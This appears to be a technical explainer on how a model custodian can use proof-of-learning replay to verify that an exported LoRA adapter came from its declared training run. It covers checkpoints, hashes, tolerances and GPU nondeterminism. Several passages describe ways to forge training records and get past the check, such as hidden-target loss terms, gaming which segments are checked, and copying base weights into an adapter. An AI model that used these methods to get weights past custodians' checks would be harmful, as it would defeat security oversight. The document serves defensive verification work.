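# Using proof-of-learning to verify that an exported adapter came from its declared training run

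## What does a custodian need to know before an adapter leaves?

Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further on new data, usually to give it a new skill or habit. People seldom retrain all of a large model. Instead, they freeze the original, called the base model, and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights (the numbers that make up a model) that changes how the base model behaves when the two are loaded together. Many of the strongest base models are closed, which means that outsiders can send them prompts, but their billions of weights stay on machines the developer controls. An outsider who wants to fine-tune a closed model usually has to work inside a secure environment, and anything she makes remains there until someone releases it.

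Proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, is a method for checking how a set of trained weights was produced. A verifier repeats recorded stretches of the training and compares the resulting weights with the recorded ones.

Suppose a university researcher has spent a month fine-tuning a closed model in a secure enclave, a walled-off computing environment. She declares that she trained on 16,000 dialogues, went through them three times in batches of 16 (3,000 steps in all), and saved her progress every 100 steps. She wants to take the resulting adapter, a file of about 100 megabytes, home to study its weights, and to share it with a colleague who has access to the same base model at another site. The custodian, the party that holds the base model and decides what may leave, opens the file and finds tens of millions of decimal numbers. These look much the same whether her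 account is true, false or muddled, and the custodian can't recall the file once it has left.

### How an adapter comes about

Training runs in small steps. At each step the code takes a batch of examples, measures how far the model's output is from the desired output (the loss), and works out for every trainable weight which direction of change would raise the loss. That list of directions is the gradient. The code then moves each weight a little the opposite way:

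θ(next) = θ − η · g

where θ stands for the trainable weights, g for the gradient and η for the learning rate, a small number that sets the step size. This is gradient descent. Each step starts where the previous one ended, so a change at step 10 carries through to step 3,000.

Most adapters use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Take one weight matrix W in the base model, with d rows and k columns. LoRA leaves W alone and trains two thin matrices, B (d × r) and A (r × k), where the rank r is small. The adapted model uses

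W′ = W + BA

usually with a fixed scaling factor on BA. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 8, B and A together hold 65,536 numbers against 16.8 million in W, or about 0.4%. That is why the file is small enough to carry.

B starts at zero and A starts with random values, so their product is zero and the adapted model is exactly the base model before the first step. The gradient for A contains B as a factor, so at the first step it is zero and only B changes, in a way that depends on the random values in A. A verifier who starts from a different A will therefore end up with different matrices, even with the same data and code. The code also has to run each batch through the base weights W to compute any gradient, so nobody can repeat the training without those weights, which the custodian has in this setting.

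Two adapter files can differ in every entry and still behave identically, because doubling every number in B and halving every number in A leaves the product BA unchanged.

The finished adapter is also not enough to restart training partway through. Common optimizers, the routines that turn gradients into weight changes, store running averages of past gradients for each trained weight. The exported file normally leaves out this optimizer state. Here, a checkpoint means the adapter's weights at one step together with the optimizer state at that step. The custodian also needs a record of the random choices, including the starting values of A, the shuffling of the data, and any noise deliberately added during training. A program makes these choices with a random number generator that starts from a single number, the seed, and the same seed in the same software gives the same choices. The training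 record consists of the data, data order, code, settings, seeds and checkpoints.

The researcher can use hashes to make any later change to that record detectable. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short string. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to build two files with the same string. If the researcher gives the custodian the hash of her dataset before training, she has made a commitment, which means she can't swap the dataset afterwards without the hashes failing to match. If someone could guess the data, she first mixes in a secret random string so that the hash doesn't confirm the guess. A commitment can show that a record hasn't changed, but not that it was true to begin with, because the researcher could have hashed an invented training log.

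### Provenance, compliance, harmlessness

The custodian's worry about the file bundles together three claims, and evidence for one of them is often poor evidence for the others.

Provenance is the claim that the adapter came from the declared run, with the declared data, code, settings and base model. Compliance is the claim that the run used permitted code and stayed within any other terms the custodian had agreed to. Harmlessness is the claim that the file reveals nothing it should not, such as private training data or information about the base weights.

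Whether an adapter's declared provenance is true is a separate question from whether the adapter should be exported. Suppose a researcher writes a script that copies a slice of the base weights into the adapter, and declares that script in full. Replay, which repeats the training from a recorded checkpoint, would reproduce her file and confirm its provenance, but a reviewer who read the script would refuse the export. Or suppose she mixes up two files and submits an adapter from a run that used a different learning rate. Its declared provenance is false, even though the adapter may be compliant and harmless. A correctly declared run of approved code can also leave traces of its training data in the weights, and replay does not remove them.

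Proof-of-learning addresses provenance. The other two checks depend on it, including the check for leaks, which custodians presumably care about most. A code reviewer reads the declared code, and a privacy reviewer reads the declared dataset. If the adapter came from different code or data, their reviews don't apply to it.

### Who already holds the evidence

How much the custodian still has to find out depends on who ran the machine.

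In the simplest arrangement, the researcher submits a job and the custodian runs it. The custodian then has the code, the settings, the seeds and its own logs, and it can hash the adapter as soon as the job writes it. If the researcher later asks to export a file with the same hash, the match nearly settles where the file came from. Replay would mainly catch faulty hardware or a dishonest employee. The custodian may not have the data, though, since the researcher might want to keep them secret. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial of this kind by Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy tools. Anthropic could see the institute's code but not its biology questions, the institute could not see the weights, and the enclave issued certificates that it had run only the code both sides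 had approved. The run took under two hours. The trial is only a partial precedent, because it used the public model GPT-2 in place of a secret one and the job was an evaluation with no training.

An adapter's origin is harder to establish when the researcher works interactively. She has a terminal in the enclave, tries twenty variants, stops some, resumes others with new settings, and keeps the one she likes. The custodian still owns the hardware and the base weights, and it may have command logs and copies of intermediate files, but it has no clear record linking one set of inputs to one adapter. The researcher assembles the training record herself afterwards, and nothing prevents her from writing numbers into the adapter file by some route other than training. Restricting the software offers limited protection. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed set of controls for the most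 sensitive models, places fine-tuning inside "Weight Enclaves" that execute only authorised software, but an authorised Python interpreter will run almost any script unless the custodian authorises the scripts too. Proof-of-learning has the most to add in this arrangement, because the custodian has everything it needs for a replay but doesn't know for certain how the adapter was made.

The third possibility is that the run took place on hardware the custodian does not control, such as a partner's data centre that holds a licensed copy of the base model. Apart from its own copy of the base weights, the custodian has only what the researcher sends: the data, logs, checkpoints and adapter. If the partner's machines support attestation, a signed statement by trusted hardware about which program ran, the custodian could ask for it.

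In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) considers a similar situation, with governments in the custodian's place. A prover trains a model and wants to show a verifier that it followed the rules. The prover keeps a transcript of the training, with data, hyperparameters and intermediate checkpoints, and the two sides test whether retraining from it leads to the weights that the chips' firmware logged. Shavit assumes a "covert adversary", someone who will break the rules only if she can still look compliant. That seems about right for a researcher with a career and future access to lose, and it means that a check which catches most cheats can deter nearly all of them. The rest of the scheme transfers less well. It relies on logging firmware and an inspected supply of chips, and Shavit says that it does not apply to small-scale training, which includes most adapter runs.

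### Declarations go wrong without anyone lying

Checking an adapter's provenance is probably often a matter of catching wrong labels rather than fraud, although terms like "prover" and "adversary" can suggest fraud.

Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, wanted to study what happens when people merge several public LoRA adapters into one model, and found that some of their candidates were not what the listings promised. They applied two checks. The base model named in the adapter's configuration file had to match the intended base model exactly, and the total size of the weight change had to exceed 1.0. (They measured size as the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, of the scaled product BA across all layers. Using the product avoids the doubling-and-halving problem.)

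One adapter, listed as a coding specialist for Llama-3.1, had a total change of 0.02, while the four adapters that Aharon and colleagues kept ranged from about 1.1 to 16.6. Loading it left the base model unchanged to within rounding error. Another adapter was listed on the hub as suitable for Llama-3.1, but its configuration file named Llama-3, the previous version. Its total change was large, about 46, and was fitted to the wrong weights. When they added it to a merge of the four sound adapters, accuracy on a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems fell from 61.5% to 38.1%. Nothing in the paper suggests bad faith in either case. Someone could have uploaded the wrong file or assumed that the two versions were interchangeable.

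It is unclear how common this is. In a random sample of 80 adapters from searches for two base models, only 6 passed both checks. But 41 of the 62 that loaded failed because they named a different base model from the one under test, and many of those may be correctly labelled adapters for that other model. The low pass rate therefore reflects the search results more than false declarations. Another 11 had a near-zero change. If the same cut-off of 1.0 applied, some of these may be lightly trained rather than empty, since one working adapter scored 1.07. The two failures examined by hand are better evidence than the percentages.

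Aharon and colleagues also ran the models with and without each adapter on ten short prompts and compared the predictions, which gave a more useful result for a custodian. The empty adapter was obvious, but the wrong-base adapter's effect on the predictions fell within the range of the sound ones. So a custodian who loads the researcher's adapter, tries a few prompts and sees plausible answers has learned very little about where it came from. The configuration check did catch the wrong-base adapter and takes almost no effort, but it only compares one declaration with another, so it would have missed a wrong name in the configuration file. Replay on the declared base model should expose that error, because the gradients depend on the base weights. In a secure enclave, the mistake is most likely to happen when the custodian updates the base model in the middle of a project and the researcher's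 paperwork names the wrong version.

### What current access programmes require

Most outside researchers never get as far as requesting an export. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access, where an evaluator sends queries and reads the answers, as typical of current third-party evaluations. Anthropic's programme for external researchers gives them API credit, typically $1,000, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025). *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) places custom fine-tuning at the deeper end of its scale of access, and warns that without safeguards, deeper access could make weight theft easier. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) rates write access to a model's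 internals, which includes fine-tuning, as the riskiest kind of access, though it describes its ratings as indicative.

Outside evaluators' access widened in the autumn of 2026. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, who may receive model checkpoints, source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months under what its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "scoped rules of access". The terms vary between assessors. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on security or intellectual-property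 grounds.

These programmes' public rules about what may leave mostly cover reports. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Apollo has a similar arrangement with OpenAI, and the blogger thezvi quotes its terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The SL5 standard does cover files. It caps the outbound bandwidth of a Weight Enclave, and anything above the cap leaves on encrypted physical media. But a cap designed to prevent model theft is poorly suited to controlling adapters, which can be much smaller than the model. The six Llama adapters that Aharon and colleagues examined took up between 13 and 640 megabytes, while their base model takes up roughly 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight.

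None of these programmes appears to have published a provenance check for exported adapters, though private contracts may contain one. The question may also not have come up, since an evaluator who works on company hardware and publishes a report has no particular need to take weights away. Anthropic's terms with METR would obstruct an export before provenance became an issue, because model architecture is off limits and the shapes of the B and A matrices alone reveal the dimensions of the layers they attach to.

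## How does proof-of-learning check a training run?

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed the method so that the owner of a stolen model could prove she had trained it, and so that a company that outsources training to other people's machines could check that those machines had done the work. In an export request, the researcher is the prover, who did the training, and the custodian is the verifier. Most of the procedure carries over to this use, and some of it gets easier, but the original guarantee covers less than a custodian needs.

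### The record

The training record consists of four ordered lists, indexed by training step:

- the weights, saved every k steps and left blank in between
- the indices of the examples in each batch, which give the data order
- a hash of each batch, so that nobody can swap the examples later
- the settings, such as the learning rate, optimizer, loss function and model architecture

A verifier can start in the middle of a run because each step of gradient descent depends only on the current training state, the next batch and the settings. Replaying the recorded batches from one checkpoint with the same settings therefore reproduces the next checkpoint, apart from small differences between machines. Jia and colleagues write their formulas for plain gradient descent, where the checkpoint only needs to contain the weights. Most LoRA runs use Adam or a similar optimizer, and Shavit notes that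 the checkpoint should then include the optimizer's state too. An honest researcher who left it out would probably fail at the first replay.

With E passes through the data (epochs), S steps per epoch and |W| for the size of one checkpoint, the record takes up

storage = (E · S / k) · |W|

The researcher with 16,000 dialogues has E = 3, S = 1,000 and k = 100, so she saves 30 checkpoints. At 100 megabytes each, they take up 3 gigabytes, or about 9 if Adam's two running averages each take as much room as the weights. If she had retrained every weight of a 16-gigabyte model, the weights alone would have taken up 480 gigabytes. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes an auditing scheme for commercial fine-tuning that saves space in the same way, by storing the small adapter matrices at each checkpoint and the frozen base weights only once.

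The prover has to store the checkpoint weights themselves. Hashes would take almost no space, but the verifier couldn't use them for the comparison. Replay produces weights that are very close to the recorded ones but not identical, and any difference changes the hash.

When training ends, the prover encrypts the record with the verifier's public key, signs it with her private key, and publishes or timestamps it. These precautions make sense in an ownership dispute, where a rival might copy the record and claim to have had it first. An export request has no rival claimant, so the encryption matters less. The timestamp is still useful because it fixes the record before the custodian starts checking, but it doesn't show that the record existed during training. Some later designs close part of this gap by requiring more details to be fixed before the first training step. For example, *OVIG*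 (2026), a replay scheme for outsourced training, fixes the batch schedule and the replay procedure in the task description.

Under what Jia and colleagues call lazy verification, the prover publishes only the hashes of her batches and keeps the examples private until the verifier asks for them. Without the hashes, she could submit made-up checkpoints and then search for data that fit them. A replay still needs the real examples. For parties who can't share them, Jia and colleagues suggest cryptographic methods, which require more computation. Shavit instead proposes running the checks on a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The prover supplies the data there, and the verifier learns whether the checks succeeded. A secure enclave could presumably serve the same purpose for an adapter, if the researcher trusts it with her data.

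### Where the run started

The verifier checks the signature, decrypts the record, and then checks the starting weights before replaying any training steps. Replay alone isn't enough because a thief could train someone else's finished model for a few more steps and claim that the finished model was a random initialization, and every step in the thief's record would replay correctly.

If the prover says that she started from random weights, the verifier applies a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to each layer. The test compares the distribution of the layer's values with the declared random distribution, and the record fails if any layer is too unlikely a draw. The test is sensitive to even a little training. When Jia and colleagues trained two image classifiers, one failed after seven training steps on average and the other after a single step, when both were still barely better than guessing. But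 the test doesn't depend on the order of the weights within a layer, so someone could rearrange them in any way without changing the result.

If the prover started from already trained weights, she must supply an earlier proof-of-learning for them. That proof may depend on a still earlier one, and so on back to a random start. Jia and colleagues call this a chain of trust. The verifier keeps a list of the proofs it has already accepted, so most links need only a lookup. The chance that an honest chain passes is the product of the chances that its links pass. If each honest proof passes 98% of the time, a chain of three passes about 94% of the time. Jia and colleagues warn that very long chains could become impractical.

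Taken literally, this requirement means that a researcher who fine-tuned the whole model would need a proof-of-learning for its original training, because all fine-tuning starts from trained weights. Hardly anyone could provide one. An adapter mostly avoids the problem because the trained part of its starting point is the base model, which stays frozen. The custodian already holds that file and can load its own copy for the replay, so it doesn't need proof of where the base model came from.

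That leaves the starting values of the two small matrices. *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced the method, specifies the usual initialization, in which B is all zeros and A is random. The custodian can check that every entry of B is zero. It can also regenerate A from the declared seed, using the same software on the same type of device, and compare the entries directly instead of using a statistical test. Shavit recommends a known random number generator and a short seed for the same reason. The researcher could still try many seeds and pick a convenient one, but the custodian can prevent this by choosing the seed itself.

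Starting B at zero is a convention, however, so the custodian has to write it down as a rule. One of the matrices has to be nonzero, because with both at zero the gradients are zero too and the adapter never learns anything. *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics* (2024) also considers starting with A at zero and B random. The product is still zero, but the training goes differently. Other methods start with a nonzero product. *GoRA* (2025) lists several that compute the starting matrices from the base weights, the model's internal activations or gradients on the training data. One of them, PiSSA, fills A and B with the most important components of the base weights. A custodian should be especially wary of PiSSA, because the file would contain a compressed extract of the closed model before the first training step.

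The chain of trust is needed again when a researcher resumes from last week's adapter, as people who work interactively often do. B no longer starts at zero, so the custodian also needs the record of the earlier run. Shavit warns about provers who report one long run as several short ones, each "initialised" where the previous one ended. If the custodian accepts last week's adapter without its record, the researcher can leave out whatever she did last week.

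### Which segments the verifier replays

For every epoch, the verifier measures how far the weights moved in each segment between consecutive checkpoints, then replays the Q segments with the largest movement. To replay a segment, it checks the batches against their hashes, loads the starting checkpoint, runs k training steps with the recorded data and settings, and compares the result with the ending checkpoint. If the distance between the result and the ending checkpoint exceeds the tolerance in any replayed segment, the whole record fails.

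The cost is of the order of

E · Q · k update steps

against E · S for the original training, so the verifier repeats a fraction Q · k / S of the run. With Q = 1, the custodian in the example replays 3 segments, which is 300 steps out of 3,000, or 10%. With Q = 2 it replays 20%.

A smaller checkpoint interval k therefore reduces the verifier's computation but increases the researcher's storage. If she saves every 10 steps, checking one segment per epoch takes only 1% of the original computation, but her stored weights grow to 30 gigabytes. Jia and colleagues point out that many people already save a checkpoint once per epoch, so a record with k = S needs no additional storage. At that interval, however, checking one segment per epoch means replaying the entire run, so the verifier saves no computation.

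They also work out how much of the dataset D the verifier can expect to see:

|D| · [1 − (1 − Q · k / S)^E]

For 16,000 dialogues, three epochs and Q = 1, this comes to about 4,300 dialogues. A researcher with confidential data may care more about that number than about the cost of computing.

Jia and colleagues chose to check the largest weight changes with a particular forgery in mind. A thief who has someone's finished model trains it for one more epoch to get a genuine ending, briefly trains a fresh model from random weights to get a genuine beginning, and joins the two records. The only false segment is the one where the weights jump from the fresh model to the stolen one. Jia and colleagues' experiments had 390 steps per epoch and a checkpoint at every step, so a verifier who replayed one random step per epoch would have had a 1 in 390 chance of finding the jump. A verifier who replayed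 the largest step in each epoch would always have found it, because the jump was far larger than any real training step.

Checking the Q largest updates in each epoch works much less well against someone who knows the rule. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that a forger can raise the learning rate to add Q genuine but very large updates to each epoch, so that the verifier checks those instead of the false segments. They suggest using a larger Q, adding some random checks, or looking for a collapse in the model's performance at those points. In an ordinary adapter run, the researcher may also be able to predict which segments will be checked. The learning rate usually falls during training, so the segment with the largest movement will probably be near the start of each epoch. Later attacks exploited this selection rule, among other things.

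More recent designs still replay segments of the training run but change how those segments are selected. In *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), the scientist commits to her checkpoints, and the segments are then drawn using randomness generated after her commitment. *OVIG* also requires the provider to commit to the segments' endpoints before any segments are sampled.

An honest mistake such as a wrong learning rate or the wrong version of the base model affects every segment, so the first replay should expose it whichever segment the custodian picks. A wrong data file that the researcher used for only half an epoch is easier to miss.

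### One segment by hand

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the adapter has four trained weights, two in B and two in A. The custodian replays steps 1,000 to 1,100, the second-epoch segment in which the weights changed most.

| | B, first | B, second | A, first | A, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded at step 1,000 | 0.5000 | −0.2000 | 0.1000 | 0.4000 |
| Recorded at step 1,100 | 0.5200 | −0.2400 | 0.1400 | 0.4800 |
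| Replayed to step 1,100 | 0.5201 | −0.2402 | 0.1402 | 0.4804 |

The custodian loads the weights in the top row along with their optimizer state, runs the 100 recorded batches, and gets the bottom row. The reproduction error is the distance between the recorded and the replayed weights at step 1,100:

√(0.0001² + 0.0002² + 0.0002² + 0.0004²) = 0.0005

The verifier should choose a tolerance before it sees the result. Jia and colleagues require a value above the error that honest replay produces and below the distance between two models that different people trained independently with the same method. In a blog post about the work, *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning* (2021), Jia, Yaghini and colleagues give a rule of thumb that the tolerance should be 100 times smaller than the distance between independent models. If two independent runs of this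 tiny adapter end up 1.0 apart, the tolerance is 0.01. The error of 0.0005 is well below that, so the segment passes.

Suppose instead that the researcher had declared half the learning rate she used. The replay would move roughly half as far, to 0.51, −0.22, 0.12 and 0.44. The distance from the recorded checkpoint would be 0.05, five times the tolerance, so the record would fail. The custodian could tell from the distance that something in the declaration was wrong, but not what it was, or whether the researcher had lied or copied the setting from the wrong file.

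The rule of thumb can give too generous a tolerance for adapters, because two independent runs start from different random values of A, so part of the distance between the finished matrices was there before training. If the learning rate has fallen by the end of the run and the weights move only 0.008 over the last segment, a record that repeated the previous checkpoint would pass with a tolerance of 0.01. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) instead divide the reproduction error by the average of the recorded and replayed weight movements. By this measure, the honest segment in the table has an error of about 0.5%, the one with the wrong learning rate about 67%, and the copied checkpoint 200%.

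The custodian also has to compare the file the researcher wants to export with the last checkpoint in the record. People often convert an adapter to a lower numerical precision, or rescale its matrices, before they share it. The exported file then no longer matches the weights that the replay supports, so the custodian should either redo the conversion itself or ask for the unconverted file.

### Why the training method has to be on a list

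Replay shows that the recorded procedure leads from one checkpoint to the next, but this establishes very little if any procedure is allowed.

Jia and colleagues discuss a forger who already has the final weights and adds a term to the loss function that pulls the model towards them at each step. A verifier who ran the same code would get the same checkpoints. They reject such a record because the added term uses the final weights before the training has produced them. More generally, they require each algorithm in a record either to be on a list that the verifier has accepted in advance or to have its own proof-of-learning. The method for choosing random starting weights must also come from a known list.

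The accepted list lets a custodian reject scripts that replay would pass, such as one that copies base weights into the adapter. A list for adapters might contain the standard next-word prediction loss, two or three common optimizers, data shuffling from a declared seed, and LoRA with its B matrix initialized to zero.

Such a list would suit a researcher who wants to teach the model a new task with ordinary methods, but it would suit many safety researchers badly because they often write their own loss functions, for instance to suppress a behaviour or change what happens in a particular layer. The custodian can add a new method after reviewing it, and replay will then work as usual. The review has to be careful, because the loss with a hidden target is also a custom loss function, and a hurried reviewer could mistake it for a legitimate one.

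### What a forgery is supposed to cost

Jia and colleagues state the guarantee in terms of computation and storage. Checking a record should cost no more, on average, than the original training. And forging one should cost no less:

expected cost of forging ≥ expected cost of training

"Proof-of-Learning: Definitions and Practice" considers four kinds of forgery: an exact copy of the true record, a different but valid record for the same weights, an invalid record that passes anyway, and a valid record for a near-copy of the model. If a thief retrains the model from scratch using the full amount of computation, the paper terms the result an "honest spoof". It doesn't count this as a failure, because having the stolen model didn't save the thief any computation.

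Their main argument for the guarantee concerns forgers who work backwards from the finished weights. Such a forger has θ(T), the weights after the last step, and needs some earlier weights θ(T − 1) that satisfy

θ(T − 1) − η · g(θ(T − 1)) = θ(T)

The unknown weights appear twice, since the gradient g depends on them. No formula solves for them in a neural network, so the forger has to guess the weights, compute the gradient there, check the error, and guess again. Each guess takes about as much computation as a training step, so going back T steps takes at least as much as training for T steps. In the experiments, it took at least ten times as many gradient computations as training. The forger could try to save work by taking fewer, larger steps, but when Jia and colleagues tested this on a small network that reads handwritten digits, the reproduction errors grew quickly once the learning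 rate went above 0.0001. He also has to end up at a believable random initialization. When Jia and colleagues traced larger image classifiers back 50 steps, the weights they reached failed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. With an adapter, the forger would have to reach a B of exactly zero and the one A that the seed produces, which seems harder still.

This is good evidence against one family of attacks, but Jia and colleagues present the claim about working backwards as a conjecture. Nguyen and colleagues note that later work constructed records that pass the check using less computation than an honest run, which soon disproved the broader hope that no forgery could do so.

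But suppose the guarantee had held up perfectly. It would still be the wrong one for an export decision.

Requiring a faked record to take at least as much computation as the training is the right standard for an ownership dispute. In their blog post, Jia and colleagues compare owning a model to owning a car, which you own because you spent money on it. A thief's only advantage is that he didn't pay for the training, and he loses that advantage if faking the record costs him as much. The standard also suits outsourced training, where a dishonest worker wants to collect the fee without doing the computation and gains nothing from a fake that takes more computation than the job.

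A researcher who wants to get a forbidden adapter past the custodian isn't trying to save computation. She may have trained on data she had no permission to use, or want to hide what some of the code did, and she may be willing to do a second or even a tenth run to get a clean record. Adapter runs are also cheap. If the honest run took an afternoon on one machine, proof-of-learning guarantees only that a forgery takes at least an afternoon too. Shavit notes that governments and large developers might accept double the training bill to hide a violation. This applies even more strongly to adapters, where double the bill may still be a small sum.

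The researcher also knows more than the forger Jia and colleagues considered. They assumed he had the finished weights, the dataset and all the settings, but not the prover's random choices, such as the seeds and the batch order. The researcher made those choices herself and has the true record, so she can keep most of it and change only the part she wants to hide.

An ownership dispute and a custodian's check of an exported adapter differ in what counts as a forgery. Suppose the trainer finds a second dataset that, with honest training, leads to the same adapter. This does no harm in an ownership dispute, because she did the work twice. But the custodian's check fails completely, because the privacy reviewer would read the wrong data. Choi and colleagues make the same distinction. Proof-of-learning only has to withstand forgers who use less computation than the original run, whereas their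 stricter goal, proof-of-training-data, has to withstand any forger whose attack is computationally feasible.

The custodian can count the machine hours used inside the enclave, an advantage that the general argument leaves out. The researcher can't compute gradients without the base weights, so any forgery that needs many gradients has to happen there. If the researcher asks to export the result of a single afternoon's run and the logs show two weeks of heavy use, the custodian has a reason to ask questions. In interactive work that reason is fairly weak, because a researcher who honestly tried twenty variants before choosing one will have similar logs.

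## How exactly can a training run be repeated?

A verifier needs a tolerance because two runs with the same data, settings and seeds usually end with slightly different weights. In 2021, Jia and colleagues concluded that nobody could reproduce a long run exactly. Researchers have since done it for several models. A custodian who controls the machines for both the original run and the replay has an easier problem than most of them did.

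### Why the same inputs give different weights

Computers store a model's weights as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. The computer rounds after every addition, so the total depends on the order in which it adds. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a forum summary of a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an extreme example with three numbers:

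(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the upper sum the 0.1 vanishes, because the format has no room for it next to a 21-digit number. The numbers in a training run are closer in size, so a different order usually changes only the last digit or so. But a single training step contains billions of additions, and graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training, get their speed by splitting long sums into pieces and working on many pieces at once. Several things can change the order in which they combine the pieces:

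- Some kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations on a GPU, add each piece to a shared total as soon as it is ready. Programmers call these atomic additions. Their order can change between two runs on the same chip.
- A kernel may split the same sum differently when the batch is larger or smaller, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains.
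- GPU types differ in their number of compute units and the size of their memory caches, so the software divides the work differently on each.
- When several GPUs share a model or a batch, they have to add up their partial results, and the order depends on how many GPUs there are.

The same seed can also produce different random numbers on different GPUs. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, found that a seed in PyTorch, the standard training library, gave the same random numbers on five GPU types when generating up to 40,960 numbers at a time, but beyond that an older GPU's numbers differed from the rest. An adapter's random A matrix with 4,096 columns is under this limit at rank 8, with 32,768 numbers, but over it at rank 16, with 65,536. A custodian who regenerates the rank-16 matrix from its seed on a different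 GPU could therefore get the wrong matrix even if the declaration is honest.

Adapters also seem more likely than ordinary models to be affected by atomic additions. According to the Thinking Machines post, as quoted by Willison, a software developer and blogger, a language model usually answers a prompt without any atomic additions, and its answers vary mainly because batch sizes vary. However, some LoRA kernels use atomic additions. *Reproducible LoRA Inference Through Deterministic Split-K Reduction* (2026) describes a test of 27,440 multiplications by the A matrix, each run five times on identical inputs. With atomic additions, 22% of the output numbers differed between runs, and the average difference was about 0.00000001. A kernel that added the pieces in a fixed order gave no differences.

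That test involved running adapters rather than training them, but retrained adapters also vary. In *AQLoRA* (2026), accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.24 points across three LoRA runs with the same seed and 0.25 points across six runs with different seeds. Three runs are too few to measure the spread well, but fixing the seed evidently didn't make the results repeat. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reports that a LoRA model for spotting unsafe prompts changed its label on 132 of the 1,709 test prompts after retraining with the same seed. A fully fine-tuned model, retrained the same way, gave identical probabilities on all of them. Some of the LoRA model's changes could have come from running the adapter, but a custodian shouldn't assume that default settings will reproduce an adapter.

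### How a rounding difference grows

Jia and colleagues measured how far apart two runs of the same training end up. They trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, for 78,000 steps on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training images, then repeated the training with the same starting weights and batches. They divided each reproduction error by the distance between two independently trained models, so an error of 1 means the repeated run ended as far from the original as an independently trained model would.

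Replaying each step separately from its recorded starting weights produced an error of at most about 0.001, but replaying the whole run from the beginning produced an error of up to 0.955. PyTorch's deterministic operations reduced the whole-run error to 0.569, but they slowed training considerably and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. They didn't reduce the error on the larger ResNet-50.

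The whole-run error is so large because every step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. Suppose that two runs have reached weights θ and θ + e, so that e is the gap between them. After one more step of plain gradient descent on the same batch, the gap is

e(next) = e − η · [g(θ + e) − g(θ)] + z

where z is the new rounding difference from that step. The old gap carries over, and it also changes the gradient, which can shrink it or widen it. Where the loss curves upwards like a bowl, both runs slide towards the same point and the gap tends to shrink, unless the learning rate is so high that they overshoot. Where the loss curves downwards like a ridge, they slide apart.

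If the gap widened by a hypothetical 1% at every step, it would grow 2.7-fold over a 100-step segment and about 9 trillion-fold over 3,000 steps. A real gap would level off once the runs were about as far apart as unrelated ones, which is roughly where ResNet-20 ended up. Starting the replay from a checkpoint resets e to zero, so only the rounding differences since that checkpoint can grow. Jia and colleagues found that one checkpoint per epoch, or every 390 steps, was enough to keep the error well below 1. For ResNet-20, checkpointing worked better than using deterministic operations over the whole run, and it didn't affect speed or accuracy.

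Some runs drift less than ResNet-20 did. Srivastava and colleagues trained ten pairs of models that differed only in GPU type, and the weights ended 1.1 apart on average, compared with 133 for pairs that differed in data order. An adapter run of a few thousand steps may drift much less than a run of 78,000, but the custodian would have to measure that for its own set-up.

z comes from the order of additions and from rounding, and software can control both. Jia and colleagues instead modelled z as random noise from the hardware and its low-level software. If fresh noise enters at every step, the number of possible paths grows exponentially with the length of the run, so they thought exact repetition was impossible.

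### Repeating a run on the same kind of GPU

Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, distinguish determinism, where a computation gives the same result every time on the same machine, from reproducibility, where it gives the same result, bit for bit, on different hardware. Determinism is much easier to achieve. Srivastava and colleagues fixed the software version and seed, used PyTorch's deterministic settings, and got identical results every time they repeated a run on one type of GPU. This held for ResNet-50 (23 million weights) and for fine-tuning GPT-2 (117 million). The runs diverged when they changed the GPU type.

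Deterministic settings mostly replace atomic additions with additions in a fixed order, which slows training because some chips have to wait for others' results. In language models, the slowdown is mainly in attention, the operation that relates each word to earlier ones. *DASH* (2026) reports that the deterministic mode of FlashAttention-3, a widely used attention kernel, can lower throughput by up to 37.9%. Rescheduling the work made the backward pass, which computes the gradients, up to 1.28 times faster in that mode. LoRA runs are also slowed, because their gradients still pass through the frozen base model.

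### Keeping a log of rounding decisions

Srivastava and colleagues wanted an auditor to be able to repeat a training run on a different type of GPU from the trainer's. In their method, the trainer computes each layer's output with 64-bit numbers and then rounds it to 32 bits. Results from different GPUs usually differ only in the extra digits, which rounding removes.

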